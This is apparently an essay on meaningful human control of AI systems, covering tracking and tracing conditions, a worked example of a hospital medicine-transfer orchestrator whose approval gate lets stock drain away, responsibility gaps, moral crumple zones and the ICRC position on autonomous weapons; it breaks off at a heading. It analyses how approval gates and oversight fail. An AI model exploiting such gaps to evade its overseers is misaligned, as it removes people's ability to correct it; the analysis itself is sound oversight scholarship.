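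In 2020 Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio proposed sorting the reasons a system might answer to by how close they are to the action. Suppose a driver steers right to leave the motorway, leaves the motorway to go home, goes home to get to bed early, and goes to bed early to work well the next day. All of these reasons explain the same turn of the wheel. The nearest reasons, which they called proximal, tend to be simple and close in time to the action. Distal reasons are further off and more general, and they include plans, values and the norms that come with a person's role.

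Baum and colleagues use this distinction to explain how a system can respond well to every immediate reason and still go wrong. A car can slow, merge and give way when it should and still fail to follow the driver's plan to get home safely rather than quickly. They add an invented example of an AI secretary that handles correspondence for the head of a research group. During one week the secretary declines several meetings, each for a good reason, such as a slot that is already full. But students tend to ask at short notice, so most of the declined meetings are with students. The head might have agreed with each refusal, but she regards supervising students as one of her main duties and would reject the overall pattern if she saw it.

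In the hospital group, a proximal reason for a transfer is that a city ward will run short tonight. A distal reason might be that every hospital in the group, including the smallest, should be able to treat the emergencies it receives. The proximal reason can fully justify one transfer, while the distal reason may matter very little for any single transfer but a great deal for thirty together.

### Reasons people have, and reasons there are

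The word "reason" has a second ambiguity, and *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) argued that it matters for anyone who wants to build such a system. A motivating reason is what moves a person to act, usually a belief together with a desire. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of an action, whether or not anybody has noticed it. In Veluwenkamp's example, Alida takes an umbrella to work because she believes it will rain and doesn't want to get wet. If it isn't going to rain, she has a motivating reason to take the umbrella but no normative one. Motivating and normative reasons can each be proximal or distal, so the two distinctions are separate.

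Veluwenkamp found that other writers on tracking usually described it in terms of intentions, plans or goals, which are close to motivating reasons. He thought this was a mistake, and his argument draws on Fischer and Ravizza. A person with an irresistible addiction acts on motivating reasons, since they want the drug and believe that taking it will satisfy the want. They lack control because they can't act on the good reasons they have to stop. If the tracking condition is appealing because of theories of responsibility like Fischer and Ravizza's, it must be about good reasons too.

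Some philosophers hold that a person's normative reasons always depend on their motivations, which would make the two harder to distinguish. Veluwenkamp replied that many of them mean the motivations a person would have under ideal conditions. On that view, it would still be wrong for a system to follow the motivations people actually have.

On his reading, an approval gate must do more. Suppose the reviewer accepts a transfer of medicine out of a rural hospital because they believe building work has emptied half its wards, but the work finished last week and the wards are full. The software does exactly what the reviewer decided, and patients lose medicine they need. This differs from the workflows Deng and colleagues found, which went ahead after a rejection because of a fault that better code can fix. If the system must track normative reasons, passing on the reviewer's answer isn't enough,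 and some part of the mechanism has to respond to how full the wards really are.

Veluwenkamp then raised a difficulty for his own reading. People want meaningful human control partly so that they can tell who is responsible when something goes wrong, and several supporters of the theory had used tracking for this purpose, holding that the people whose reasons the system follows are responsible for what it does. This works only if reasons belong to particular people, as some do on many moral theories. If I should visit my mother because she is my mother, that is a reason for me and not for a stranger, and philosophers call it agent-relative. But if I should visit her only because the visit will produce a certain amount of happiness, anybody who could produce as much has the same kind of reason, which makes it agent-neutral.

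Classical utilitarianism treats all moral reasons as agent-neutral. If it is correct, any moral reason the reviewer has to protect the rural hospital's stock is equally a reason for the engineer, the supplier and the chief executive. Even if a system followed that reason perfectly, this would not show which of them was in control.

Veluwenkamp saw three possible responses. Supporters of tracking could deny that all reasons are agent-neutral, but this would conflict with a family of widely held moral theories. They could go back to motivating reasons, which do belong to particular people, but they would then lose the support of theories like Fischer and Ravizza's. Or they could assign responsibility through the tracing condition instead of tracking, which is the option he preferred.

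Baum and colleagues offer another answer, that the relevant distal reasons come from people's roles. Keeping unpublished work confidential may be a good idea for everyone, but the head of the research group has a duty to do so as a member of her institution, and a duty to supervise these students as their supervisor. The reasons a system should follow are then hers because of the positions she holds. Baum and colleagues accept that their theory therefore applies only where somebody holds such a role.

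The answer is plausible for a secretary with a single employer, but it creates a problem in the hospital group. The duty to keep every hospital supplied probably belongs to a chief pharmacist or the group's managers, and the reviewer's duty may be only to check the plan in hand for errors. The reviewer would then not be the person whose role supplies the distal reason, and the approval gate could work as intended without involving that person.

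Veluwenkamp's reading also seems to have a drawback. The commander who deliberately breaks the law acts on motivating reasons, while the facts about the civilians nearby count against the attack. If tracking means following normative reasons, the weapon fails the condition, and a deliberate crime counts as a loss of control. That sounds odd, because the commander is plainly in charge. It sounds less odd if tracing alone determines who is responsible, since the commander would be responsible either way.

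### Four reasons at the approval gate

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count operators, interface and machine as one system, so the fair way to test the hospital group is to treat the orchestrator and the reviewer as a single mechanism. The orchestrator doesn't need to understand morality if the reviewer does. For any given reason against a transfer, the test is whether its presence would change how the mechanism behaves.

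The reviewer can most easily act on a reason they can see in the plan. Suppose one step moves 200 vials of an antibiotic out of a district hospital by evening. The reviewer has heard that the hospital admitted several children with meningitis this morning, which the forecast doesn't yet reflect, so they reject the plan. They would have accepted it without the admissions. The mechanism therefore passes, even though none of its software has any information about meningitis.

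But the reviewer objected to one step, and the rejection stopped all 40. Another step may have been to send a scarce heart drug to a hospital that will run out tonight. The reviewer then has strong reasons to stop one step and keep the other, but a veto offers only the proposed plan or the old one. Letting the reviewer strike out individual steps would allow up to 2⁴⁰ versions of the plan, about a trillion, but these would still leave out the best response if that is to take the vials from a third hospital. Magentic-UI lets users edit their plans, so this limit comes from the design of the gate, not from the idea of approval.

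**A reason may concern something that the summary leaves out.** A step reads "move 200 vials of insulin to the city hospital by evening", and one of the calls behind it books a van without requesting refrigeration, though insulin has to stay cool. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of AI agents, makes the general point that a user who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in the details of a call. The reviewer sees the same sentence whether or not the van is refrigerated, and gives the same answer. The mechanism therefore fails to respond to the need for cooling, much as the classifier failed on huskies in the snow.

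Another part of the mechanism might catch the error. For example, an engineer could have made the booking service refuse any insulin order that lacked refrigeration. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow designers' reasons to count, so the system would then respond to the right reason. That would be human control, but it would come from the engineer, and the reviewer's approval would add nothing.

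Other reasons arise only after the reviewer has approved a plan. For example, a reviewer approves a plan at noon to move a blood-clotting drug out of a hospital, and at one o'clock a coach crash fills the hospital's emergency department. The next review is at four. With reviews every four hours, events that happen at random times wait two hours on average for the next one. The tracking condition requires the mechanism to adjust when new facts change people's reasons, and the approval gate can't do that until the next review. Someone at the hospital might refuse to load the van, but that would be control outside the approval gate.

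By four o'clock the reviewer has heard about the crash, and the drug has gone. A rejection now would keep the noon plan running, even though the crash counted against that plan. The reviewer has no way to answer "stop". *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) lists what a person needs besides the power to reject or modify a plan, including the power to pause execution, revoke the system's credentials and restore a safe state. If an agent has already done something irreversible before it asks, the survey calls this "notification rather than control".

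### Two per cent at a time

The remaining kind of reason concerns the trajectory. Suppose that every plan moves 2 per cent of a rural hospital's remaining stock of an antibiotic to larger hospitals, each time for a sound local reason, such as a ward running short or a van already going that way. Deliveries replace exactly what the rural hospital's own patients use, so only the transfers change its stock. After *n* accepted plans, the hospital has 0.98ⁿ of what it started with. If it starts with 1,000 vials, its stock changes over the five days as follows.

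| Accepted plans | End of day | Vials left | Vials moved by the latest plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 886 | 18 |
| 12 | 2 | 785 | 16 |
| 18 | 3 | 695 | 14 |
| 24 | 4 | 616 | 13 |
| 30 | 5 | 545 | 11 |

After 30 plans, the hospital has about 55 per cent of its stock left. Reviewers have approved every transfer, and each one was reasonable in itself. The transfers even look more reassuring over the week, because each moves 2 per cent of a shrinking stock, from 20 vials in the first plan to 11 in the last.

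No reviewer saw more than a third of these transfers. The first-shift reviewer approved removing about 158 of 455 vials without seeing how much stock remained.

If tracking depended only on what the reviewers had in mind when they accepted each plan, the system would do very well, because they wanted to help a ward that was short and it did. But the rural hospital is losing its ability to cope with an emergency. This counts against the transfers, though no reviewer had it in mind because nobody knew. It is a normative reason that motivated nobody, which is a good argument for Veluwenkamp's reading. One could also say that the reviewers cared about rural patients all along, and that the system failed to track this more distal motivation. Either way, the reasons for single transfers are not enough to explain what went wrong.

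A lucky rejection wouldn't help much. If a reviewer rejected one of the 30 plans, and the old plan kept running without repeating its own transfer, the hospital would end the week with 557 vials instead of 545. If one of the three reviewers rejected every plan they saw, 20 plans would still go through and 668 vials would be left. The stock would still have fallen by a third, and the whole group would have worked from old plans for a third of the week.

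### What the reviewer would have to see

Defenders of approval gates can fairly reply that a human reviewer can reject a plan for any reason, while software responds only to reasons that someone has built into it or that it has learned. A pharmacist who sees that a rural hospital has lost a fifth of its antibiotics will know at once that something is wrong, even if nobody wrote a rule about it. Reviewers are not limited to proximal reasons. The reviewers in the example failed because they couldn't see the pattern, so the remedy is to show it to them.

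Fischer and Ravizza's theory gives this reply some support. As Veluwenkamp summarises it, the mechanism must recognise the relevant reasons in many circumstances but has to act on them only in some. A reviewer who rarely rejects a plan could therefore still be responsive to reasons if they would regularly recognise a bad pattern, which depends on what the screen shows.

For that, the reviewer would need both the remaining stock beside each transfer and the total change in stock since some earlier date, across all three shifts. Baum and colleagues similarly require that people be able to inspect many actions together, so that they can see drift as a pattern, and that a person be able to get through the material. If the group had 12 hospitals and 500 medicines, the reviewer would have 6,000 separate stock trends to check, and a ten-minute review would allow a tenth of a second for each.

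So the software has to choose which trends to show. Suppose it warns the reviewer whenever a proposed plan would leave a hospital with less than 80 per cent of the stock it had at the start of the week. In the example, the warning would appear with the 12th plan, at the end of the second day, while the rural hospital still had 801 vials. The stock would not reach 545 for another three days, so a pattern can sometimes become visible early enough for the reviewer to act.

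But the warning can miss slower losses. If each plan moved half a per cent instead of 2 per cent, the 42 plans of a seven-day week would take away 19 per cent of the hospital's stock, just under the limit. The software would start counting afresh on Monday, and after four weeks the hospital would have 43 per cent of its original stock left without any warning having been given. A longer window would catch this, but the managers would have to decide how long it should be and how much loss is too much. They would therefore be judging what the group owes its smallest hospital before the reviewer saw any plan.

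Warnings also cover only the patterns that somebody thought to look for. Baum and colleagues expect more from inspection. The head of the research group may never have written down that students come first, and may realize she thinks so only when she sees a week of refusals. A pharmacist with time to look through the week's transfers could make a similar discovery about rural hospitals, but not in a ten-minute review of 40 steps.

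Once the reviewer has seen the pattern, a rejection has to affect what the orchestrator does next. Otherwise it will propose another 2 per cent four hours later in response to the same shortages in the city. Baum and colleagues require that the reason behind a correction reach the system in time for the next round. In the hospital group, the planner has to receive the reason "the rural hospital is running too low", not just a "no".

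The 199 vials already moved are in other hospitals. The reviewer can keep the remaining 801 where they are by rejecting the 12th plan, but the next plan will propose moving 16 of them. To get the 199 back, someone has to be able to ask for a plan that returns them.

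## 2018 to 2021: the tracing condition, or who understands and answers for the system

The tracking condition can show that a system failed to respond to a reason without showing who should have acted. In the example, the rural hospital lost 455 vials in five days, and three reviewers had each accepted transfers that looked sensible. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore set a further condition, tracing, which concerns what the people around the system understand. Veluwenkamp preferred to assign responsibility through tracing alone.

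### Responsibility that reaches back

Tracing grew out of the ownership requirement in Fischer and Ravizza's theory of guidance control. Someone who has been brainwashed or subliminally persuaded may respond well to reasons, but those reasons come from whoever manipulated them. Fischer and Ravizza therefore also require people to take responsibility for the way they decide. People do this when they see that their decisions affect the world and that others may react to them morally, for instance by blaming them, and have suitable evidence for both beliefs. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin. That person can't blame the coin afterwards, because they relied on it knowing the outcome would be random.

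The word "tracing" comes from a related idea, that responsibility for an outcome can trace back to an earlier choice. A drunk driver who causes a crash may be unable to judge or steer at that moment, but is still responsible because they chose to drink knowing that they would drive. Responsibility can also trace back to somebody else. If a stranger tampered with the brakes or drugged the driver's tea, the driver has an excuse.

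Responsibility also does not always stay with the person who makes the final choice. In a well-known example, a captain tells a man called Jim to pick one prisoner for execution and threatens to execute all of them if he refuses. The philosopher Frances Kamm argues that responsibility traces back to the captain, who created the threat and left Jim only tragic options. The hospital reviewer's options were far milder, but someone else had set them too. At four o'clock, after the coach crash, the reviewer could only accept a new plan or let the noon plan continue.

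These cases involve one person's earlier and later choices, or one person interfering with another. Machines with many makers require a fuller account, and van den Hoven had already worked through such a case in aviation. A collision avoidance system steers an aircraft away when another comes dangerously close. In a split-second emergency, pilots leave the manoeuvre to the system by default. They can override it, and airlines have policies for when they should, for example when the other pilot has obviously overridden theirs. Van den Hoven argues that before pilots enter this environment, they must check, or have others check for them, that it will let them do what they ought to do. If a pilot skips the check and later can't avoid a collision because of how the system works, the responsibility traces back to the skipped check.

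The pilot also relies on engineers, inspectors, mechanics and administrative staff. If one of them fails to do their part and the pilot has no way of knowing, responsibility traces back to that person instead. Designers also have a duty to build the system so that users can make such checks without undue difficulty.

A pharmacist who starts work as a reviewer is in a similar position. Before the first shift they should ask what happens after a rejection, who can stop a plan, and whether anybody adds up the transfers. If the software gives them no way to find out, its designers have failed in their duty. If the pharmacist finds out and warns the managers, but the managers change nothing, a later shortage traces back to the managers.

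### One person who meets both parts

The tracing condition has two parts. For a system to be under meaningful human control, at least one person who helps to design, program, operate or deploy it must

- understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and the possible effects of using it, and
- understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may have legitimate moral reactions towards them because of how it affects the world and the role they hold.

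The same person has to meet both parts of the tracing condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven show why with the example of an autonomous weapon whose programmers know its limits very well. The programmers don't feel responsible for how armed forces use it, because they assume that commanders will make the morally important decisions. The commanders accept that those decisions are theirs, but they overestimate the weapon because they lack training or experience. Nobody intends to misuse it, and the programmers already know what the commanders needed to know. There is still a responsibility gap, because nobody both understands the weapon's limits and feels responsible for its use.

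A conversation might close this gap. If a programmer explains the system's limits to the commander and the commander understands them, the commander meets both parts of the condition. Much of the condition therefore requires an organisation to ensure that knowledge reaches the people who expect to answer for the result, or that the people with the knowledge accept that they will have to answer for it too.

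Tracing is also meant to prevent accidents. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want people along the chain who are able and motivated to prevent harm, and they warn against treating the condition as a way to find someone to blame.

*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) worded the tracing condition more strictly. For each of the system's relevant actions, at least one person must have sufficient knowledge of what the system can and can't do, sufficient moral awareness of their own role, and the capacity to fulfil that role. Under the 2018 wording, a person who lacked this knowledge but could have acquired it might have qualified.

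### Must the decision come close to the event?

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also used the tracing condition to address an older dispute. By their account, Peter Asaro, a critic of autonomous weapons, holds that a human operator must make a "near-time decision" to start each attack, while Roorda holds that humans can exercise control through planning.

Roorda (2015), in *NATO's Targeting Process*, argues that the usual picture of a weapon selecting targets with no human "in the loop" omits most of the targeting process. Political leaders first approve broad sets of targets. Military staff then go through six phases, considering the law at each one. They analyse the commander's goals, develop and check targets, work out which weapons would suit them, assign those weapons, plan and carry out the mission, and assess the results, which feed into the next round. As Roorda reads it, the law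 requires lawful results, so a weapon need not be able to tell a soldier from a civilian if people use it only where its abilities are good enough.

Planning then leads to one decision, after which people can no longer influence the direct effects. For a cruise missile that operators can reprogramme in flight, Roorda places this decision at the point when reprogramming stops being feasible. For a platform that searches an area for enemy tanks, it comes at launch, perhaps long before the platform fires. The person deciding must know the situation, how the weapon should behave, how things may change before it takes effect, how good the intelligence is, and what the orders and the law require. If that person isn't convinced that the effects will be acceptable, they should cancel or keep planning, for example by choosing a smaller area or a shorter mission, or by securing a perimeter so that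 the situation can't change.

Under Asaro's view, an approval gate before every cycle would be necessary but probably insufficient. In the hospital group, the reviewer decides on all 40 steps of a plan at once, just before the first step and nearly four hours before the last. If the counterpart of an attack is a single transfer that could leave patients without a drug, somebody should decide on each such transfer shortly before it happens.

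On Roorda's view, the group wouldn't need a gate in every cycle. Managers could decide in advance which hospitals and drugs the system covers and how much stock must stay in each place, and then start it. Philosophers later asked whether managers can answer for harm that follows from such conditions. The gate would matter as the point of no return, since the reviewer can't stop a plan after accepting it. If somebody could stop it, the point of no return for each box would be when its van leaves, or later if the driver can turn back.

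But Roorda's argument depends on people doing the planning. In a note, he calls the idea of machines taking over the whole process, from setting goals to deciding when and where to launch, "very disturbing, but fortunately also very unrealistic". An orchestrator doesn't set the hospital group's overall goal, but it does choose the transfers, match them to vans, schedule them, monitor the results and plan again, which in NATO's procedure is largely the work of officers. The reviewer makes something like Roorda's final decision, but without the weeks of human work meant to inform it. So even by Roorda's standard, which asks for less human involvement than Asaro's, an approval gate on a machine-written plan is weaker than it looks.

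Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Asaro and other critics that present robots that could start attacks unsupervised in unstructured surroundings would not be under meaningful human control. They also accept Roorda's point that control can work from a distance, and agree that a recognised set of roles and duties helps to make people answerable. But the tracing condition leads them to doubt existing procedures, because a procedure can require a commander to assess a weapon without giving the commander the ability to do so.

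In a working paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) argue that control at the planning stage is too permissive, while a single strict rule for every weapon and every use would be too restrictive. Planning-stage control gives little help with targets that turn up unexpectedly, they argue, and is especially troubling when the weapon operates among civilians. Their middle position suggests that the hospital group need not treat all of its deliveries alike. Bandages could go out under standing limits, while a scarce antibiotic might need a decision for each transfer. The tracing condition applies to whatever timing the group chooses, because adding more gates would not correct a reviewer's misunderstanding of the system.

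### What a general has to know, and what a reviewer has to know

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven draw on Dan Saxon, a former prosecutor at the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, to explain how much understanding is enough in the case of weapons. Saxon listed six things that a general must consider before deploying an autonomous weapon, and warned that they would add to the demands on an "already taxed mental capacity". The list carries over fairly easily to medicines, but the right-hand column is an adaptation that Saxon did not propose.

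| What Saxon's general must consider | A counterpart for the hospital reviewer |
|---|---|
| The weapon's range, accuracy and explosive power compared with weapons that people operate, and whether civilians may be present | How accurate the forecasts are compared with a pharmacist's own estimates, and which patients depend on the stock |
| Whether the weapon can comply with international humanitarian law in this particular place | Whether the system can respect the group's duties to patients for this drug at this hospital |
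| Whether the mission or the conditions call for closer human supervision | Whether an outbreak or a recall calls for shorter cycles or separate approval of some steps |
| Whether anyone will be able to deactivate the weapon immediately | Whether anyone can halt the plan after approval |
| How robust the software is, and whether an enemy could tamper with it or take it over | Whether a faulty data feed, a replaced model or an intruder could change the forecasts or orders |
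| The technical, operational and legal training of the weapon's operators or monitors | The reviewers' training in the software, the supply chain and their own duties |

Ten minutes would allow 100 seconds for each of these questions and no time to read the plan. Reviewers have to settle most of them before the shift starts, leaving only the parts that concern today's patients and conditions for the review. A reviewer who has never had the chance to do so will understand very little when asked to approve the plan, however carefully they read it.

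Roorda noticed that the more sophisticated a weapon is, the more a commander may want to restrict it, because the commander no longer understands how it will respond. A hospital's old rule, "order more when fewer than 100 boxes remain", may work badly, but any pharmacist can predict its orders. An orchestrator that uses traffic, forecasts and prices may do much better on average and still need tighter limits, at least until somebody understands it well enough to loosen them.

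Saxon and others also worry that people may feel less responsible as they come to depend on computers for their decisions. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that a strict legal duty won't help if commanders don't feel that the system's actions are theirs.

### Who meets both parts in the hospital group?

Suppose the orchestrator comes from a software company, the forecasts from a second firm and the purchasing service from a third. The group's operations director bought the system, and the chief pharmacist is responsible for supply.

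The three reviewers know that others may blame them, because their names are on the decisions. They know the drugs, and each can understand a transfer as the plan describes it. None of them knows that the orchestrator treats every shortage as a new problem and keeps no count of what it has already taken from a hospital. Each sees ten of the week's 30 plans, so together they see all 30. But one person has to meet the condition, so their combined knowledge doesn't satisfy it unless they tell one another what they saw.

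An engineer at the company that develops the orchestrator knows about the missing count. She assumes that customers will set their own limits on how far stock may fall, and has never thought she might have to answer for a shortage at a rural hospital. She is in the same position as the weapon's programmers.

**Service suppliers.** The forecasting firm knows that its model treats a ward's orders as a sign of need. It may not know that another company's software uses its forecasts to decide which hospital loses stock. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of thirty experts in Valencia, describes this as the normal condition of AI agents. Different parties maintain the model, the orchestration layer, the tools and the data. The law assigns duties to roles such as provider and deployer, which don't fit neatly onto the whole workflow.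 A supplier can do its own job properly and still be unable to help anyone understand the combined system.

The hospital group can't meet the condition because it is an organisation, and the condition requires a human. The operations director expects to answer for the system because he decided to buy it, but he knows it only from the sales demonstration. The chief pharmacist also expects to answer for supply, and may believe that the reviewers are watching the totals.

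The engineer understands the danger, and the director and the pharmacist expect the blame, but no one person does both. The pharmacist is probably the best person to close this gap, because she already feels responsible and an hour with the engineer could teach her what she doesn't know about the software. Under the 2021 wording, she would also need the power to do something about the danger, for example by setting a minimum stock for each hospital.

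*Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* (2023) points out that specialised committees and review boards make many high-risk decisions about care, and that having helped to cause an outcome isn't enough to make somebody morally responsible for it. A committee that included the engineer and the pharmacist would bring their knowledge into one room, but someone there would still have to combine it and regard the result as their own.

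It also matters whether the condition applies to each transfer or to all 30 together. In this example, the reviewer on duty may well meet both parts for one transfer, but nobody meets them for all 30. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci ask for a suitable person for each relevant action. This leaves open whether a week's transfers count as one action, much as the law of war leaves open where one attack ends. A company that examined the transfers one at a time could find a responsible person for each and still miss the loss of 455 vials.

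The 2018 phrase "in a position to understand" can hide the same problem. At the reviewers' pace of 15 seconds a step, the chief pharmacist could read all 1,200 of the week's steps in five hours every Friday. She or he would then be in a position to understand what the system had done, but the vials would already be in other hospitals. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue more generally that experts can sometimes explain a complex system after the fact, even though nobody could have understood it well enough in advance to prevent the harm.

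### What a signed log can't show

The hospital group can easily keep a signed log that records the reviewer's name, the time and the text of the plan for each approval. This shows who approved what, which an investigator needs to know. The tracing condition requires that the reviewer understood what the system might do and accepted that they would answer for it, and a signature doesn't prove either.

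A chief pharmacist who knows the system's limits and feels responsible for it meets the tracing condition even if the log is lost, although this would be harder to prove. The log may also be wrong. One of the workflows that Deng and colleagues tested recorded a rejection as "Approved".

The tracing condition is easy to confuse with "traceability", the engineering term for the ability to reconstruct what a system did. Jenkins and colleagues define traceability as the ability to recover the people, data, model versions, approvals and circumstances behind an outcome. They consider logs and audit trails necessary for human oversight but not sufficient, because an overseer also needs the power to intervene, access to the relevant facts, authority to act, and procedures for escalating or correcting problems. The tracing condition covers access to the facts, and its 2021 wording arguably covers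 the power and authority too, none of which a log provides at the time of the decision.

Logging also puts patients' privacy at risk. The more a medical system records, the more intimate the patient information in its audit trail, and Jenkins and colleagues see no purely technical solution. A hospital that records everything, hoping to show that it is in control, could end up with a large privacy problem and reviewers who understand no more than before.

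### Four gaps instead of one

So far "responsibility gap" has meant that nobody can fairly take the blame. The idea goes back to the philosopher Andreas Matthias's 2004 work on learning machines. According to *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), he argued that people ordinarily trace a machine's errors to its designers, owners or controllers because they control how it operates. A machine that learns from experience breaks this link. Matthias thought that society must either accept harms for which nobody is responsible or do without such machines.

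Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that this describes only one of four gaps. Suppose a child at the rural hospital doesn't get an antibiotic in time because the stock has run out. Each gap would show up at a different point in the story.

The gap in *active responsibility*, the duty to prevent harm and promote certain values, existed before the harm. People may be unaware of this duty, or aware of it but unable or unmotivated to fulfil it. The engineer didn't think the rural hospital was her concern. A reviewer who suspected a problem but didn't dare to hold up the vans would be an example of the second kind.

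When the parents ask the reviewer why the medicine wasn't there, the reviewer can only say that the plan looked reasonable. This is a gap in *moral accountability*, the duty to explain one's reasons to others. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of a doctor who can't explain a diagnosis because it came from an opaque system. They value such explanations not only for assigning blame but also because people who expect to have to explain themselves tend to think harder about what they do.

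If the hospitals are public, officials also owe an explanation to a forum that can question and judge them, such as a parliament or a court. The gap in *public accountability* arises when the real choices pass to programmers and private contractors whose work nobody scrutinises. The operations director might refer the inquiry to the software company, which might refuse to disclose how the planner works.

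Lastly, each person may have a fair excuse. The reviewer couldn't see the total, the engineer didn't know the hospital, and the director relied on both. This is the *culpability* gap that Matthias described. Organisations with many members produced such gaps long before AI. They matter partly because people who can always excuse themselves have less reason to take care, and because victims may go without compensation.

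Other philosophers think the problem is exaggerated. Simpson and Müller compare AI systems with bridges, which sometimes collapse even though everybody took reasonable precautions. On their view, society can accept some harms for which nobody is to blame if the technology reduces overall risk, keeps each person's risk as small as possible, and meets the strictest safety standard that engineers can achieve. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some culpability gaps are acceptable. But they reply that nobody has yet established what reasonable care means for AI, as engineers have for bridges, and that letting experts set the standard leaves the public without a say. *Do GenAI avatars open new responsibility gaps?* (2025) mentions more radical positions. Tigard holds that there is no gap once the concepts are clear, and List suggests that AI systems might themselves bear responsibility, as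 organisations do.

Better explanations from the software wouldn't close all four gaps, according to Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, and are not always necessary. A commander who uses a weapon knowing that it is unpredictable can be culpable for the resulting deaths, even without being able to explain any of its choices. Likewise, the chief pharmacist could answer for using a forecast that she can't explain, provided she knows how it tends to fail. This also partly answers a later criticism. Vallor and Vierkant (2024), in *Find the Gap*, call the usual focus on knowledge and control a "red herring", because cognitive science shows that people have very similar difficulties in knowing and controlling their own actions. If tracing required complete understanding, a pharmacist who ordered everything by hand might fail it too. It requires enough understanding to foresee the kind of harm that may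 occur, which the reviewers in the example lack.

### Blame and the nearest person

Requiring that somebody always answer for a system can do harm if the wrong person ends up answering. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the nearest human operator in a complex automated system can absorb the moral and legal blame, which protects the technology and the people behind it. This may happen by accident or by design. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

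Her main early example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Maintenance workers accidentally stopped the flow of water that removes heat from the reactor, and the reactor shut itself down as designed. Then a relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. A backup supply didn't work because somebody had left its valves closed after a test two days earlier, and no indicator in the control room showed this. The room also had no direct gauge for the cooling water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and switched off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the core melted.

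The press blamed human error, and a presidential commission wrote that human failures had turned a minor incident into a major accident, although it also criticised the control room and the management. Elish doesn't deny that the operators made mistakes, but she objects to blaming them alone when the designers had left out the gauge, the managers had ignored recurring clogs in the pipes and saved money on valve tests, and the regulators had ignored the problems.

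The reviewer at the approval gate could easily become a crumple zone. The screen doesn't show the remaining stock, just as the control room didn't show the water level, yet investigators can find in the log who approved each transfer. If an approval gate adds little control but always records a name, it might leave the reviewer worse off and patients no safer.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply to Elish directly. Tracing is meant to prevent scapegoating, which they define as holding people culpable who had no fair capacity to avoid the wrong. It is also meant to prevent impunity, where managers have the technical capacity but not the motivation, and users have the motivation but not the skill. A reviewer who could neither see the total nor stop the vans doesn't meet the condition, so their signature can't fill the responsibility gap. The group would have to give the reviewer that capacity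 or look for someone else who has it.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also use the tracking condition to widen the search for who is responsible. In March 2018 an Uber test car in automated mode killed a pedestrian in Arizona after its sensing system failed. The legal process focused on the safety driver, whose job was to take over in an emergency. Uber had chosen to test features that were not yet safe on public roads, and Arizona's authorities had allowed the tests because they wanted to attract technology companies. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci include Uber and the authorities because their plans shaped what the car did. They think it is fair to assign some moral culpability to both, at least at first sight, and to expect them to explain themselves to the victim's relatives and the public.

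This is a good answer to the charge that tracing endorses scapegoating, but it is less reassuring about how organisations will use the condition. Tracing requires "at least one" suitable person, and the easiest person to choose is usually the one already at the screen. A hospital group could send its reviewers on a half-day course, have them sign a statement that they understand the system, and claim to have met the condition without changing the screen or the reviewers' options. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven ask for research into what people in such roles can do and are motivated to do. That research would expose such a claim, but only if somebody outside the group checked the claim.

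A sound account of who should answer for a system also does not determine who will be held responsible. In Arizona, the company and the state had both made choices that put the car on the road, but in 2020 prosecutors charged the safety driver.

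## 2018 to November 2026: the Red Cross position and the treaty talks

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) helps victims of armed conflict and promotes the law that protects them. It has concentrated on the moment when a person switches on an autonomous weapon, whereas prosecutors and inquiries start work after somebody has been hurt. The ICRC demands that this person judge in advance every strike the weapon could make, anywhere in its area of operation and for as long as it is active.

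The ICRC developed this position in stages. In April 2018 it published a report on whether ethics provides a basis for human control over weapons. In 2020, a joint study with the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute grouped the practical means of control into limits on the weapon, control of its surroundings and human supervision. In May 2021 the ICRC asked states for new binding rules. It set out the legal reasoning behind that request in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper first published in October 2025 and updated by March 2026. The paper covers what the law requires people to know and decide, and leaves aside ethics and accountability.

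### Judging every strike in advance

The ICRC defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, strikes without further human intervention when its sensors find a match with a general target profile. This includes landmines but not missiles that steer themselves towards a target a person has already chosen, because autonomous navigation alone does not make a weapon autonomous.

Article 36 had feared that states would stretch the word "attack" to cover a long series of strikes. To prevent this, the ICRC proposes counting each time the weapon selects and engages a person or object as a separate attack, which begins when a human activates the weapon. On this reading, if a weapon strikes ten vehicles in six hours, its user has launched ten attacks at once and must have judged all ten before activating it. The ICRC acknowledges that lawyers disagree about this reading and supports it with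 a 1996 protocol on mines, which applies several of the rules on attacks when a soldier lays the mine, long before anyone steps on it.

The user doesn't know which strikes will happen, so they must judge every possible one. Each must be lawful whoever or whatever triggers it, and the user must allow for every reasonably foreseeable and relevant change between activation and strike. The ICRC thinks people can do this only if strict limits keep the number of possible outcomes small.

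One of those limits concerns what the weapon may strike. The user's judgement that a target is a military objective has to remain true until the strike. This is much easier to ensure for a tank, which is a military objective by nature and will still be one in six hours, than for a bus, which is one only because of how the army is using it. A bus that carries soldiers in the morning may be full of civilians by the afternoon. People are the hardest case, since a soldier can become protected within seconds by being wounded or surrendering. Surrender can also be hard to recognise, because a white flag means surrender to some states and a request to talk to others.

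The user must also weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage. Indirect harm counts if it is reasonably foreseeable, however late or far away it occurs. Some states prefer to measure the advantage of an attack "as a whole". The ICRC accepts this only if the strikes belong together, as when several weapons destroy the radars of one air-defence system, and form a finite event with defined limits. Otherwise, the user must weigh each strike separately.

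### Two bans and several limits

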